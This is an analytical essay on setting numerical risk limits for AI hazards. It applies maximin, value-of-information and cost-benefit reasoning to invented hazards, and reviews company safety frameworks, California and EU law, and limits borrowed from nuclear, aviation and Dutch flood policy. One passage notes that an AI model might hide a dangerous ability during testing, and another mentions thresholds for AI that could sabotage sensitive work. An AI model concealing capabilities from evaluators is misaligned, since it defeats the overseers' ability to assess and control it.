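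Sunstein considers maximin a bad general rule for regulators but describes four conditions under which it can be attractive. The first is that the worst case is very bad and fairly likely. The second is that it is very unlikely but so bad that removing it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Maximin adds little to the cost-benefit test under these two conditions. It matters more under the third, when the probabilities have fat tails, and the fourth, when nobody can assign any probabilities. Sunstein warns that even then, removing the danger may be very expensive or may sacrifice enormous gains. C meets the second condition on its mean frequency. It would meet the fourth only if the regulator rejected the analyst's 90% and 10% as guesswork.

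HSE uses a milder kind of worst-case reasoning. When an event's likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE assumes it will happen and focuses on the consequences. Its assessors build credible scenarios, moving from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one as the uncertainty grows. They must have good reason to expect serious harm, such as evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen. This excludes hazards without such support, but a regulator would still treat C, at 1 in a million, the same way as an equally deadly hazard a thousand times more frequent. HSE also says that the precautionary principle rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not acting. That is a reason to consider a safeguard, but the regulator still has to decide how much to spend on it.

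### Using a range of frequencies

A regulator who distrusts the 90% and 10% probabilities might still accept that C's frequency is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 a year. The most cautious way to use this range is to act only if every figure in it supports the same decision. The benefit-cost ratio for C's safeguard runs from 0.018 to 18, so the rule is inconclusive because the safeguard's benefits could be smaller or larger than its costs. The rule is conclusive for the steep line, since C fails it at every frequency in the range.

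A more decisive rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost at the worst frequency in the range. At 1 in 100,000 a year, C's expected harm is $100 million a year without the safeguard. With it, the total is $15 million ($10 million in harm plus $5 million for the safeguard), so the regulator should buy it. Comparing regrets, the extra expected cost of having made the wrong choice, leads to the same decision. Buying the safeguard wastes about $4.9 million a year if the frequency turns out to be low, while refusing it loses $85 million a year if the frequency turns out to be high.

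Both rules depend on the ends of the range. If one pessimistic expert persuades the analyst to raise the upper end to 1 in 1,000, the worst expected harm rises to $10 billion a year, and a safeguard costing $8 billion would pass. The least credible estimate then determines the decision, the same problem that fat tails cause for the mean.

A regulator can reduce this problem by asking how likely the worse figure must be to justify a safeguard. C's safeguard is worth its cost if the chance that the frequency is 1 in 100,000 is at least about 5.5%. In this form of break-even analysis, people judge the odds between two accounts of the hazard, which is easier than judging a frequency of one in a million. The method fails if experts disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 10%, or if neither account is right.

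### Paying to find out

The regulator could also pay for research before deciding. If a study could show for certain which of C's two frequencies is right, the regulator would buy the safeguard only if it was the higher one. There is a 90% chance that the study would avoid spending $5 million a year on a safeguard that would do almost nothing, so the information is worth about $4.4 million for each year it stays valid.

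Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study has a 20% chance of pointing to the wrong frequency, whichever one is right. If it points to the lower frequency, the chance that the higher one is right falls from 10% to 2.7%. That is below the 5.5% at which the safeguard is worth its cost, so the regulator would drop it. This study is worth about $1.8 million a year, but it also creates a 2% chance that C's higher frequency is the right one and the regulator has dropped the safeguard.

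No study could observe either frequency directly, but the gap between them might come from one step in the fault tree that a laboratory trial could test, such as whether the model helps an untrained person make a pathogen. Under the steep line, the same trial would be worth nothing, because C fails at both frequencies. HSE adds that more information does not by itself make anyone safer. Inspecting a component more often shows how likely it is to fail, but only repairing it makes failure less likely. HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", using the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

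The regulator can buy the safeguard for C while the study runs. One year of it costs $5 million and prevents $9.1 million of expected harm. If the safeguard is easy to cancel, the regulator should buy it at once rather than wait for the result.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Learning which probability is right is worth more before an irreversible step. Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone can run it. The company can't recall the weights once they are published. The model would bring its users $30 million in benefits a year for ten years, and it carries hazard C with no safeguard. A year of study would show which frequency is right. The table gives the expected net benefit over the ten years, without discounting.

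| Choice (invented) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $199 million |
| Wait a year, then publish only if the frequency is low | $242 million |
| Offer the model on the company's own servers now, and withdraw it after a year if the frequency is high | $262 million |

Publishing at once passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth $43 million more because the company can still decide not to publish. The third choice is better still, because users benefit during the first year and the company can still withdraw the model. This comparison assumes that the model is equally useful on the company's servers and that withdrawing it ends the danger. If somebody had already used the model to design a pathogen, or had stolen the weights, withdrawing it would prevent much less harm.

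Economists had a similar argument over climate change. Nordhaus and other critics suggested that governments could watch how the climate responded and correct course later. Weitzman objected that carbon dioxide stays in the air. About 70% of any carbon dioxide emitted remains after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so continuing to emit while learning was itself irreversible. A company that releases one set of weights after another while it studies the risk is also taking irreversible steps.

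The rule "wait and learn" also fails if waiting could be catastrophic. Suppose the model would help scientists stop natural epidemics, and that each year without it carries between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a million extra deaths. Releasing it carries the same risk as C, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000. Maximin gives a tie, since either choice could kill a million people. Acting only when the whole range agrees gives no answer, because the ranges overlap. Comparing the worst expected tolls favours release, at 10 deaths a year against 20 for delay. But if the upper end of C's range were 1 in 20,000, the toll from release would be 50 and the result would reverse.

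A limit line is no better here if the regulator applies it only to the release. C fails the steep line, so the regulator would forbid the model and accept the epidemic risk without testing it against that line, even though the epidemic risk would fail by a factor of at least 1,000. A consistent regulator would have to compare the two risks directly, which again means judging which of the uncertain probabilities are more believable.

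A third option may reduce both risks. The company could give the model only to a few supervised laboratories that work on vaccines and detection. This would provide much of the protection against epidemics and expose the model to far fewer people who might misuse it, and the company could widen or end access as evidence came in. It would work less well if the defences needed thousands of users, or if a rival were about to publish a similar model.

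## Turning a risk limit into rules for AI companies

Before a regulator can apply a limit line to an AI company, somebody has to translate the number of tolerated deaths into test results, because no company can test how many disasters a model will cause each year. A company can test whether the model breaks into a simulated network or gives a novice working instructions for growing a virus.

Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk limit to set a capability threshold and choose safeguards. A regulator or company sets the limit, then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI model's abilities to deaths. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold. Staff then only have to check whether a new AI model has reached the threshold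 and, if so, whether the safeguards are in place.

### From a limit to a test

The invented fault tree for hazard B, in which criminal groups attack a power grid, can serve as the risk model. It gives a rate of one disaster per 1,000 years, and the neutral line allows ten over the same period.

If an AI model tripled both the number of attempts and the chance of reaching the controls, it would lead to nine disasters in 1,000 years, just inside the limit. The company could set its capability threshold at that level and test whether attackers using the model reach the controls of a simulated grid three times as often as attackers without it. A model that multiplied both figures by five would lead to 25 disasters in 1,000 years, so the company could release it only with safeguards that prevented at least 60% of them.

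The threshold is right only while the rest of the tree stays the same, so somebody has to keep recalculating it. If the number of criminal groups doubled, a model just below the threshold would be associated with 18 disasters in 1,000 years, even with the same test results. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and ignored how likely that was. They warn that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for example when the people who want to misuse a model have no access to it.

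Under one proposal, companies would still rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. No single party has all the relevant information, since companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and how. One way to keep a company from producing a conveniently low estimate is to have a different assessor estimate the chance of each step in an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that nobody can easily manipulate the total.

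Regulators also use compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can measure training compute early, but it is a very rough guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

They also want companies to consider the risk limit when setting the capability threshold, without being bound by it. A company might keep a threshold that seems too loose under its risk model, because the capability is very useful or because the company distrusts the estimate. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but any company can find reasons to distrust an inconvenient estimate. Requiring the company to publish the estimate it overrode would be safer.

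### Choosing the limit

Someone must first choose a numerical risk limit. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in this choice: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to allow for the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when the harms, benefits and costs are all uncertain.

Shipping regulators have tried to balance harms and benefits by calculating aviation's revenue per death, with revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. If the ratio were one death per $1 billion of revenue, an AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be allowed 50 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as hazard A causes. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue leaves out many of AI's possible benefits, such as basic scientific advances. The ratio would also allow a company to cause more expected deaths as its revenue grew.

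A regulator can loosen the limit where safeguards are expensive, or keep cost out of the limit and consider it only for risks below that level, as British regulators do under ALARP. The third trade-off is between blocking safe models and allowing unsafe ones. A regulator who compares the limit with a high percentile of the estimated risk, instead of the median, accepts blocking more safe models in order to allow fewer unsafe ones.

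The number also means little until somebody defines which harms, what period and which places it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop. American nuclear regulators count the population within 50 miles of a plant when they assess societal risk. An AI company sells its services worldwide, so its limit may need to cover deaths anywhere.

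### What twelve companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Twelve companies have published the resulting safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

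Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor has already promised.

None of the twelve companies sets a risk tolerance that combines a severity with a probability. Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance, at 22%, mainly for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI and xAI quantify the harm but not its likelihood, and Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. No company explains how it arrived at its tolerance.

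The frameworks also set no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past them, so none contains a figure like the 60% in the hazard B example. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers. The companies have capability thresholds, but an outsider cannot work out how much risk a model just below one would carry.

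These scores rate only what companies have published, so a company can score well while breaking its written promises, and one with good unpublished practices scores badly. A company could also get credit for a capability threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI, whose researchers did the scoring, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the finding that no company states a tolerated probability doesn't depend on how the frameworks were scored, since anyone can check it by reading them.

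### Thresholds that moved

Thresholds are meant to be fixed in advance, but several companies have changed theirs as their models improved. xAI's draft framework, from early 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework that left them out. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".

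In April 2025, OpenAI loosened the release rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of ability that could lead to severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Under the new rules, it would release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

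That framework had its hardest test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and was rewriting the framework. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a new framework, covering a model's whole life cycle, on November 18.

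The threshold did some good, because OpenAI looked for the ability, told the public and stopped work that it would otherwise have continued. OpenAI has since released Astra models publicly, so the threshold triggered a delay and stronger safeguards rather than a ban. It is harder to judge the decision to rewrite the rules just as a model reached the threshold. OpenAI may have learned that the old rules were badly designed, or it may have loosened them because they had become burdensome, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

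Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its earlier policy had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

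Anthropic's current policy has four capability thresholds, which cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage sensitive work, and the automation of research. The threshold for novel weapons indicates a rough severity, since it concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. Instead, Anthropic will publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. So Anthropic has moved from something like a tolerability limit to something like a cost-benefit test, although the policy sets no value of a statistical life and does not require a probability estimate.

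Anthropic has also had trouble defining its thresholds. A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles in a way that automation plausibly explains. If AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year on a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The July change has a reasonable basis, since Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, but both changes ruled out a reading under which a model would cross the threshold sooner.

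These difficulties weaken the main reason for preferring capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that the research threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would have liked. OpenAI had the same problem with Astra. Researchers have also developed better methods for estimating risk. Risk estimates are probably still less reliable than capability assessments, but the difference is smaller than it was in 2024, and a company that cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold has to judge the risk anyway.

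Outside opinion on the new policy is divided. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the policy, which Anthropic can change at any time, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". On either view, the practical lesson for a regulator is that a limit does not give the public the assurance it is meant to provide if the company can rewrite it by itself.

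### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to the risk's severity and probability. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice and supplying a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the Code, developers should define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on model capabilities, and justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable, but they set the acceptable level themselves.

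California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. This gives a company a reason to write a vague framework, since a vague one is hard to violate. The fine is also small compared with the cost of some safeguards. The hypothetical safeguard against hazard C costs $5 million a year, so a company that considered only money and expected at most one fine a year would save money by violating its framework.

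The California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's legislature used 100 deaths or serious injuries and the same $1 billion in the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, before amending the act to follow California's more closely. Other definitions also pair a number of deaths with an amount of money:

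| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage divided by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| The MIT-led survey of 272 experts | More than a million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

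If a death is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths come to $500 million, half of California's figure for damage. An incident that killed 60 people and damaged nothing would therefore qualify with $600 million of harm, while one that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would not, although its harm totals $1.3 billion. The comparison is approximate because California also counts serious injuries, which are usually valued below deaths. Even so, the implied value of a death varies a thousandfold across the table, which suggests that nobody derived these pairs of figures from a common scale.

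A bigger gap is that none of these definitions includes a tolerated frequency. A point on a limit line needs both a number of deaths and a frequency, and the laws give only the number of deaths. California's 50 happens to match the anchor of the British line, but HSE also set a frequency, judging such an accident intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. Without a frequency limit, a developer that expects such an incident once a decade and one that expects it once in a million years must both describe how they manage the risk, but each can decide how much risk to accept.

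Companies also have to work with several definitions of catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and addresses statutory definitions elsewhere. A company could therefore truthfully report that a model poses little catastrophic risk under its own policy, even if the model poses considerable catastrophic risk under California's definition.

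### Risk tiers

A regulator could supply the missing frequency by dividing risk into tiers. Ziosi and colleagues point to proposals that combine quantitative tiers with models of particular scenarios, so that a capability threshold is tied to an estimate of harm. For incidents with more than 50 deaths, an invented scheme might look like this:

| Estimated frequency | What the company must do |
|---|---|
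| Above 1 in 1,000 a year | Not release the model |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year | Add specified safeguards and notify the regulator |
| Below 1 in 100,000 a year | Monitor the model in use |

The company would use its risk model to identify the abilities that put a system in each tier, then test for them. Hazard B, at exactly 1 in 1,000 a year, is on the highest boundary, and C is in the lowest tier despite its million deaths. A regulator averse to large disasters would need stricter tiers for larger death tolls, which amounts to a stepped limit line.

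Tiers are workable even when risk estimates are poor. The middle tier spans a factor of 100, so an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction covers at most two tiers, and the regulator could apply the stricter one. Waiting for a precise figure would leave companies with no limit until then. But a small change in an estimate near a boundary has large consequences, which gives companies an incentive to push the estimate down.

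### Small increases that add up

Many of the risks that AI can increase existed before it, and no AI developer is responsible for all cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that a limit for such risks should usually apply to marginal risk, which is the increase over the baseline. They want companies to state this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. On average, a 10% rise in a hazard that kills five people a year would mean an extra death every two years, while the same rise in a hazard that kills one person a year would mean an extra death every ten years.

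The choice of baseline matters more than the size of the permitted increase. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises the frequency of hazard B by no more than 10% above its current level. The increase from each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After 25 releases that each use the full allowance, B is almost 11 times as frequent as at the start and exceeds the neutral limit, even though every model passed. Ten companies that each released a model every three months could reach that point in under eight months.

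Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. They find that developers use many baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulators use a safer baseline. Under the French GAMAB principle, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a series of new systems cannot gradually become more dangerous.

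A fixed baseline would also stop the drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for novel weapons, which compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do if the best models available were those of 2023. But the developer of the 25th model could find that earlier releases had used up the allowed risk, and could fairly complain that its own model added no more risk than the others did. The regulator would then have to make every developer reduce its risk or decide which developers may use the allowance.

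Several frameworks instead compare a model with those of competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider a model's marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides on a release. Koessler and colleagues warn against also counting models that a company expects its rivals to release, because every company could then justify reckless behavior by claiming that the others were about to act recklessly.

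The argument for comparing models is that a company that holds back alone may lose business and influence without making anyone much safer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a good reason for a regulator to bind every company at once, but a weaker one for each company to lower its own standard, because its rivals can all make the same argument.

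Anthropic now has rules for cases where it judges the industry's total risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk. It must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the small-share argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and a separate oversight trust must approve. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when a close rival lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the public would most need a firm commitment in a race against such a rival.

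### Borrowing limits from aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have already chosen tolerable frequencies, and most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries. AI regulators could do the same. One advantage is that nobody chose a borrowed limit to suit a particular AI company. It would also let the public see whether the government was holding AI to a looser standard than power stations or aircraft.

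Choosing which limit to borrow is difficult because existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Britain treats such accidents in the transport of dangerous substances as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, which matches the looser of its two Canvey lines. Switzerland's limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion a year. Hazard B exceeds both, the British limit by a factor of ten and the Swiss limit by a factor of a million. For a less extreme hazard, a regulator could probably find a respectable precedent for whichever verdict they wanted.

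AI also lacks some of the conditions that made these limits workable. Aviation has good accident statistics and a natural unit of exposure, the flight-hour. American nuclear regulators compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, a competing source of electricity, but no single alternative offers the same benefits as general-purpose AI. Older industries also became safer by learning from accidents, which is a poor way to manage the risk of an irreversible disaster. Unlike a reactor component, an AI model might hide a dangerous ability during a test, which is as much a problem for capability thresholds as for risk limits.

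Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI regulators may have to derive a limit by systematically comparing costs and benefits, which few regulators have attempted. Until they do, older industries' procedures may be more useful than their numerical limits. American nuclear regulators, for example, use safety goals to judge whether all plants need a new requirement. This is similar to deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit, and it does not require the regulator to trust a separate risk estimate for every decision.

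### Who may set the limit

Setting a limit on the risk of mass deaths requires judging how to value lives and how cautious to be on other people's behalf. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgements, and mention public consultation as one way to involve the people at risk. AI companies make them now, and almost all of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to tolerate.

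The usual objection is that regulators know less about AI than the companies do. This matters more for choosing safeguards than for setting the limit. Engineers at an AI company are well placed to judge which safeguards would stop an attack, but they have no special authority on how many deaths a year the public should accept. A regulator could set the limit and let companies choose how to meet it, which would reward them for finding cheaper and better safeguards. The regulator would still have to check the companies' estimates, and might need the staff to produce its own.

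Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Some people still distrust industry-wide rules that companies propose. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. Within hours, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the industry. InfoQ quotes a commenter who accused both companies of wanting federal protection before they had to compete with Google, open models and China.

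A waiting period could still be a good rule despite that suspicion, because it needs no estimate of deaths and an inspector could check compliance from a company's records. But somebody has to decide whether 14 days or 90 is enough, and a company racing its competitors has an interest in the answer. Governments could decide instead, and Anthropic recommends that they harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. For a limit on mass deaths, they would also have to agree to count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home.

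## Combining the limit and the cost-benefit test to rank safeguards

Suppose a safety team has $25 million a year to spend on safeguards for the invented hazards A, B and C. If the team ranks the safeguards by benefit-cost ratio, A's comes first at 2.5, C's second at 1.8 and B's last at 0.45. The safeguards for A and C together cost $15 million and prevent 3.4 expected deaths a year. The team leaves the other $10 million unspent, because B's safeguard costs $20 million and would fail the cost-benefit test even if the team could afford it.

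Now suppose the team also has to stay within the steep line, 100/n². A is within it, but B exceeds it by a factor of 10 and C by a factor of 10,000. If the team deals with breaches first, it spends the whole $25 million on the safeguards for C and B, leaving nothing for A. This prevents 1.8 expected deaths a year.

Choosing B's safeguard over A's to meet the limit prevents 1.6 fewer deaths a year on average (0.9 instead of 2.5). Over a century, this choice cuts the chance of a thousand-death disaster from B from about 9.5% to 1%, but hazard A kills about 250 more people, two or three each year. Anyone who adopts the steep line should be ready to defend that tradeoff to the people who live with hazard A.

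Under the neutral line, 10/n, there is no breach, so the cost-benefit order stands and the limit costs nothing.

The trade-off also depends on the budget being fixed. With $35 million, the team could buy all three safeguards and prevent 4.3 deaths a year. The extra $10 million would pay for A's safeguard at $4 million per death prevented, well below the standard of $10 million a life. If the limit crowds out A's safeguard, the team therefore has a good case for a bigger budget.

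### The British order: limit first, then ALARP

In Britain the limit comes first, and ALARP applies below it. Ireland's petroleum safety regulator, the Commission for Energy Regulation, copied this approach, and its *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013) sets out the order plainly. Above the limit, operators must add safeguards whether or not these are reasonably practicable. They can refuse a safeguard because of its cost only once the risk is below the limit.

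HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* likewise rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, so B's ratio of 0.45 cannot justify B while B is over the steep line.

Below the limit, the cost-benefit test can require surprisingly little spending. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. That chance is one-fiftieth of the British limit for such an explosion. Eliminating the risk over the plant's remaining 25 years is worth £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the operator might have to spend only about £93,000.

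The disproportion factor makes the change at the boundary less abrupt. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE tells inspectors of major hazard sites to use a factor of at least 10 at the limit, and at least 1 or possibly 2 where the risk is close to broadly acceptable. Between those levels inspectors use professional judgement, which could decide B's case under the neutral line, where B is at a tenth of the limit. Suppose risks become broadly acceptable at a hundredth of the limit, as they do in Ireland, and the factor rises from 1 to 10 in between. If it rises in a straight line with both factor and risk on logarithmic scales, it is about 3.2 for B, and the operator must buy a safeguard that costs 2.2 times its benefit. If it rises in a straight line on ordinary scales, it is about 1.8, and the operator may refuse. The Irish regulator largely avoids this problem by demanding a robust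 justification for any factor below 10.

British law also makes no allowance for a fixed budget. HSE tells inspectors that operators must adopt every reasonably practicable option and cannot choose a cheaper one that protects people less. Under the steep line, this requires all three safeguards, which together cost $35 million a year. That works when each company pays for its own safeguards, but a public agency with $25 million still has to decide which breach to deal with first.

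It would be better to rank breaches by how many deaths the money prevents and whether it brings the hazard within the limit than to start with the worst breach. Starting with the worst, C, works here because its safeguard costs only $5 million. If that safeguard cost $25 million, the agency would spend its whole budget on C, which would still be 1,000 times over the limit, and leave B ten times over when $20 million would have brought it within the limit.

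### The Dutch rule: take the strictest of three

The Dutch approach to flood defences starts from three flood probabilities: the highest allowed by the limit on each person's risk, the highest allowed by the limit on mass deaths, and the one that gives the lowest total of building costs and expected damage. TU Delft explains that the designer can then adopt the lowest of the three, which satisfies all three criteria.

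TU Delft illustrates this with a hypothetical dike ring, an area enclosed by flood defences and high ground. A flood kills one in ten of the people there, and nobody may face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of drowning, so the flood itself may happen at most once in 10,000 years. The limit on mass deaths is 0.11/n². For the economic criterion, the usual formula for the best flood probability is

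P = I′Br/D

Here I′ is the cost of raising the dike by a metre, B is the rise in metres that cuts the flood probability by a factor of about 2.7, r is the discount rate and D is the damage. TU Delft uses values it calls arbitrary, with I′ at €5 million, B at 0.33, r at 2.5% and D at €50 million for each death. For n deaths, those figures give about 0.0008/n.

| Deaths in a flood | Individual limit | Economic optimum | Limit on mass deaths | Strictest |
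|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 230 | Individual |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 23,000 | Economic |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 9 million | Mass deaths |

The individual limit is strictest up to about 8 deaths, the economic optimum from there to about 130, and the limit on mass deaths beyond that. This is because the individual limit stays the same however many people die, while the economic optimum is inversely proportional to the number of deaths and the limit on mass deaths is inversely proportional to its square.

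The real Dutch standards came out differently. The government set them for 234 stretches of flood defence. According to *Fundamentals of flood protection* (Jongejan, Kok and colleagues, 2016), a guide published by the expert network ENW, the individual limit decided the standard for about a third of these stretches. Elsewhere the cost-benefit optimum, which valued each death at €6.7 million, was stricter and usually decided the standard. Officials then checked the F-N curve for the whole country and found it acceptable. Only six stretches, all in the south-west, have standards that reflect the large number of people a flood there could kill.

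The limit on mass deaths served mostly as a check on the other two criteria, probably in part because a flood that drowns many people also ruins many buildings, so an economic test already justifies strong dikes there. An AI-enabled epidemic would kill people without damaging buildings, so the limit might decide more cases for AI hazards than it does for floods.

One objection to the Dutch approach is that it uses a single line for very different activities. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant (2011), in *The Use of Individual and Societal Risk Criteria Within the Dutch Flood Safety Policy*, report that the line for hazardous sites, 0.001/n², began as a rule for liquefied-gas filling stations. The government later extended it to all major chemical sites, although it costs far more to reduce risk at some sites than at others. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, argues that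 pressing for uniform societal limits is to "confuse equity and efficiency". It seems right that equity does not require a uniform limit. Everyone can claim the same protection as an individual, but it is hard to see who has a right to the same F-N line for a filling station and a refinery. A regulator who wanted one line for a chatbot and a biological design tool would need an argument other than equity.

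The rule also sets targets but not the order in which to meet them. In *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*, Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp expected about half of the main flood defences to need reinforcing. The programme therefore ranks its projects nationally in a separate step.

### One cost-benefit test with extra weight on mass deaths

The last method drops the limit and accounts for the dislike of large disasters in the cost-benefit test by counting an event with n deaths as n^γ single deaths. With γ at 1.2, the ratio is 29 for C's safeguard, 3.4 for A's and 1.8 for B's. All three pass, and C's moves to the top of the ranking.

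With this method, a hazard slightly over a line does not jump ahead of one slightly under it. A company also gains nothing by splitting one hazard into several scenarios with the same death toll, because the weighted deaths add up to the same total. The drawback is that the ranking depends on γ. When γ is above about 1.32, B's safeguard overtakes A's, and the $25 million goes to C and B. When γ is 2, ranking the three hazards by weighted deaths gives the same order as ranking them against the steep line, since both calculations multiply the frequency by the square of the death toll.

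A government can also apply the weight inconsistently without noticing. According to the thesis, Dutch limits for industrial sites give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally.

### Hazards A, B and C under all three methods

The table uses the steep line. The Dutch rule limits each person's yearly risk to 1 in a million, and the table applies it by assuming that 50 million people share each hazard equally. The economic optimum is the frequency, with or without the safeguard, that gives the lower total of expected harm and safeguard costs.

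| Invented example | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguard per year | $10 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Expected deaths prevented per year | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary benefit-cost ratio | 2.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Multiple of steep limit, before and after safeguard | 0.25, then 0.125 | 10, then 1 | 10,000, then 1,000 |
| British order | Safeguard required: costs less than its benefit | Safeguard required: breach | Safeguard required: breach, which remains |
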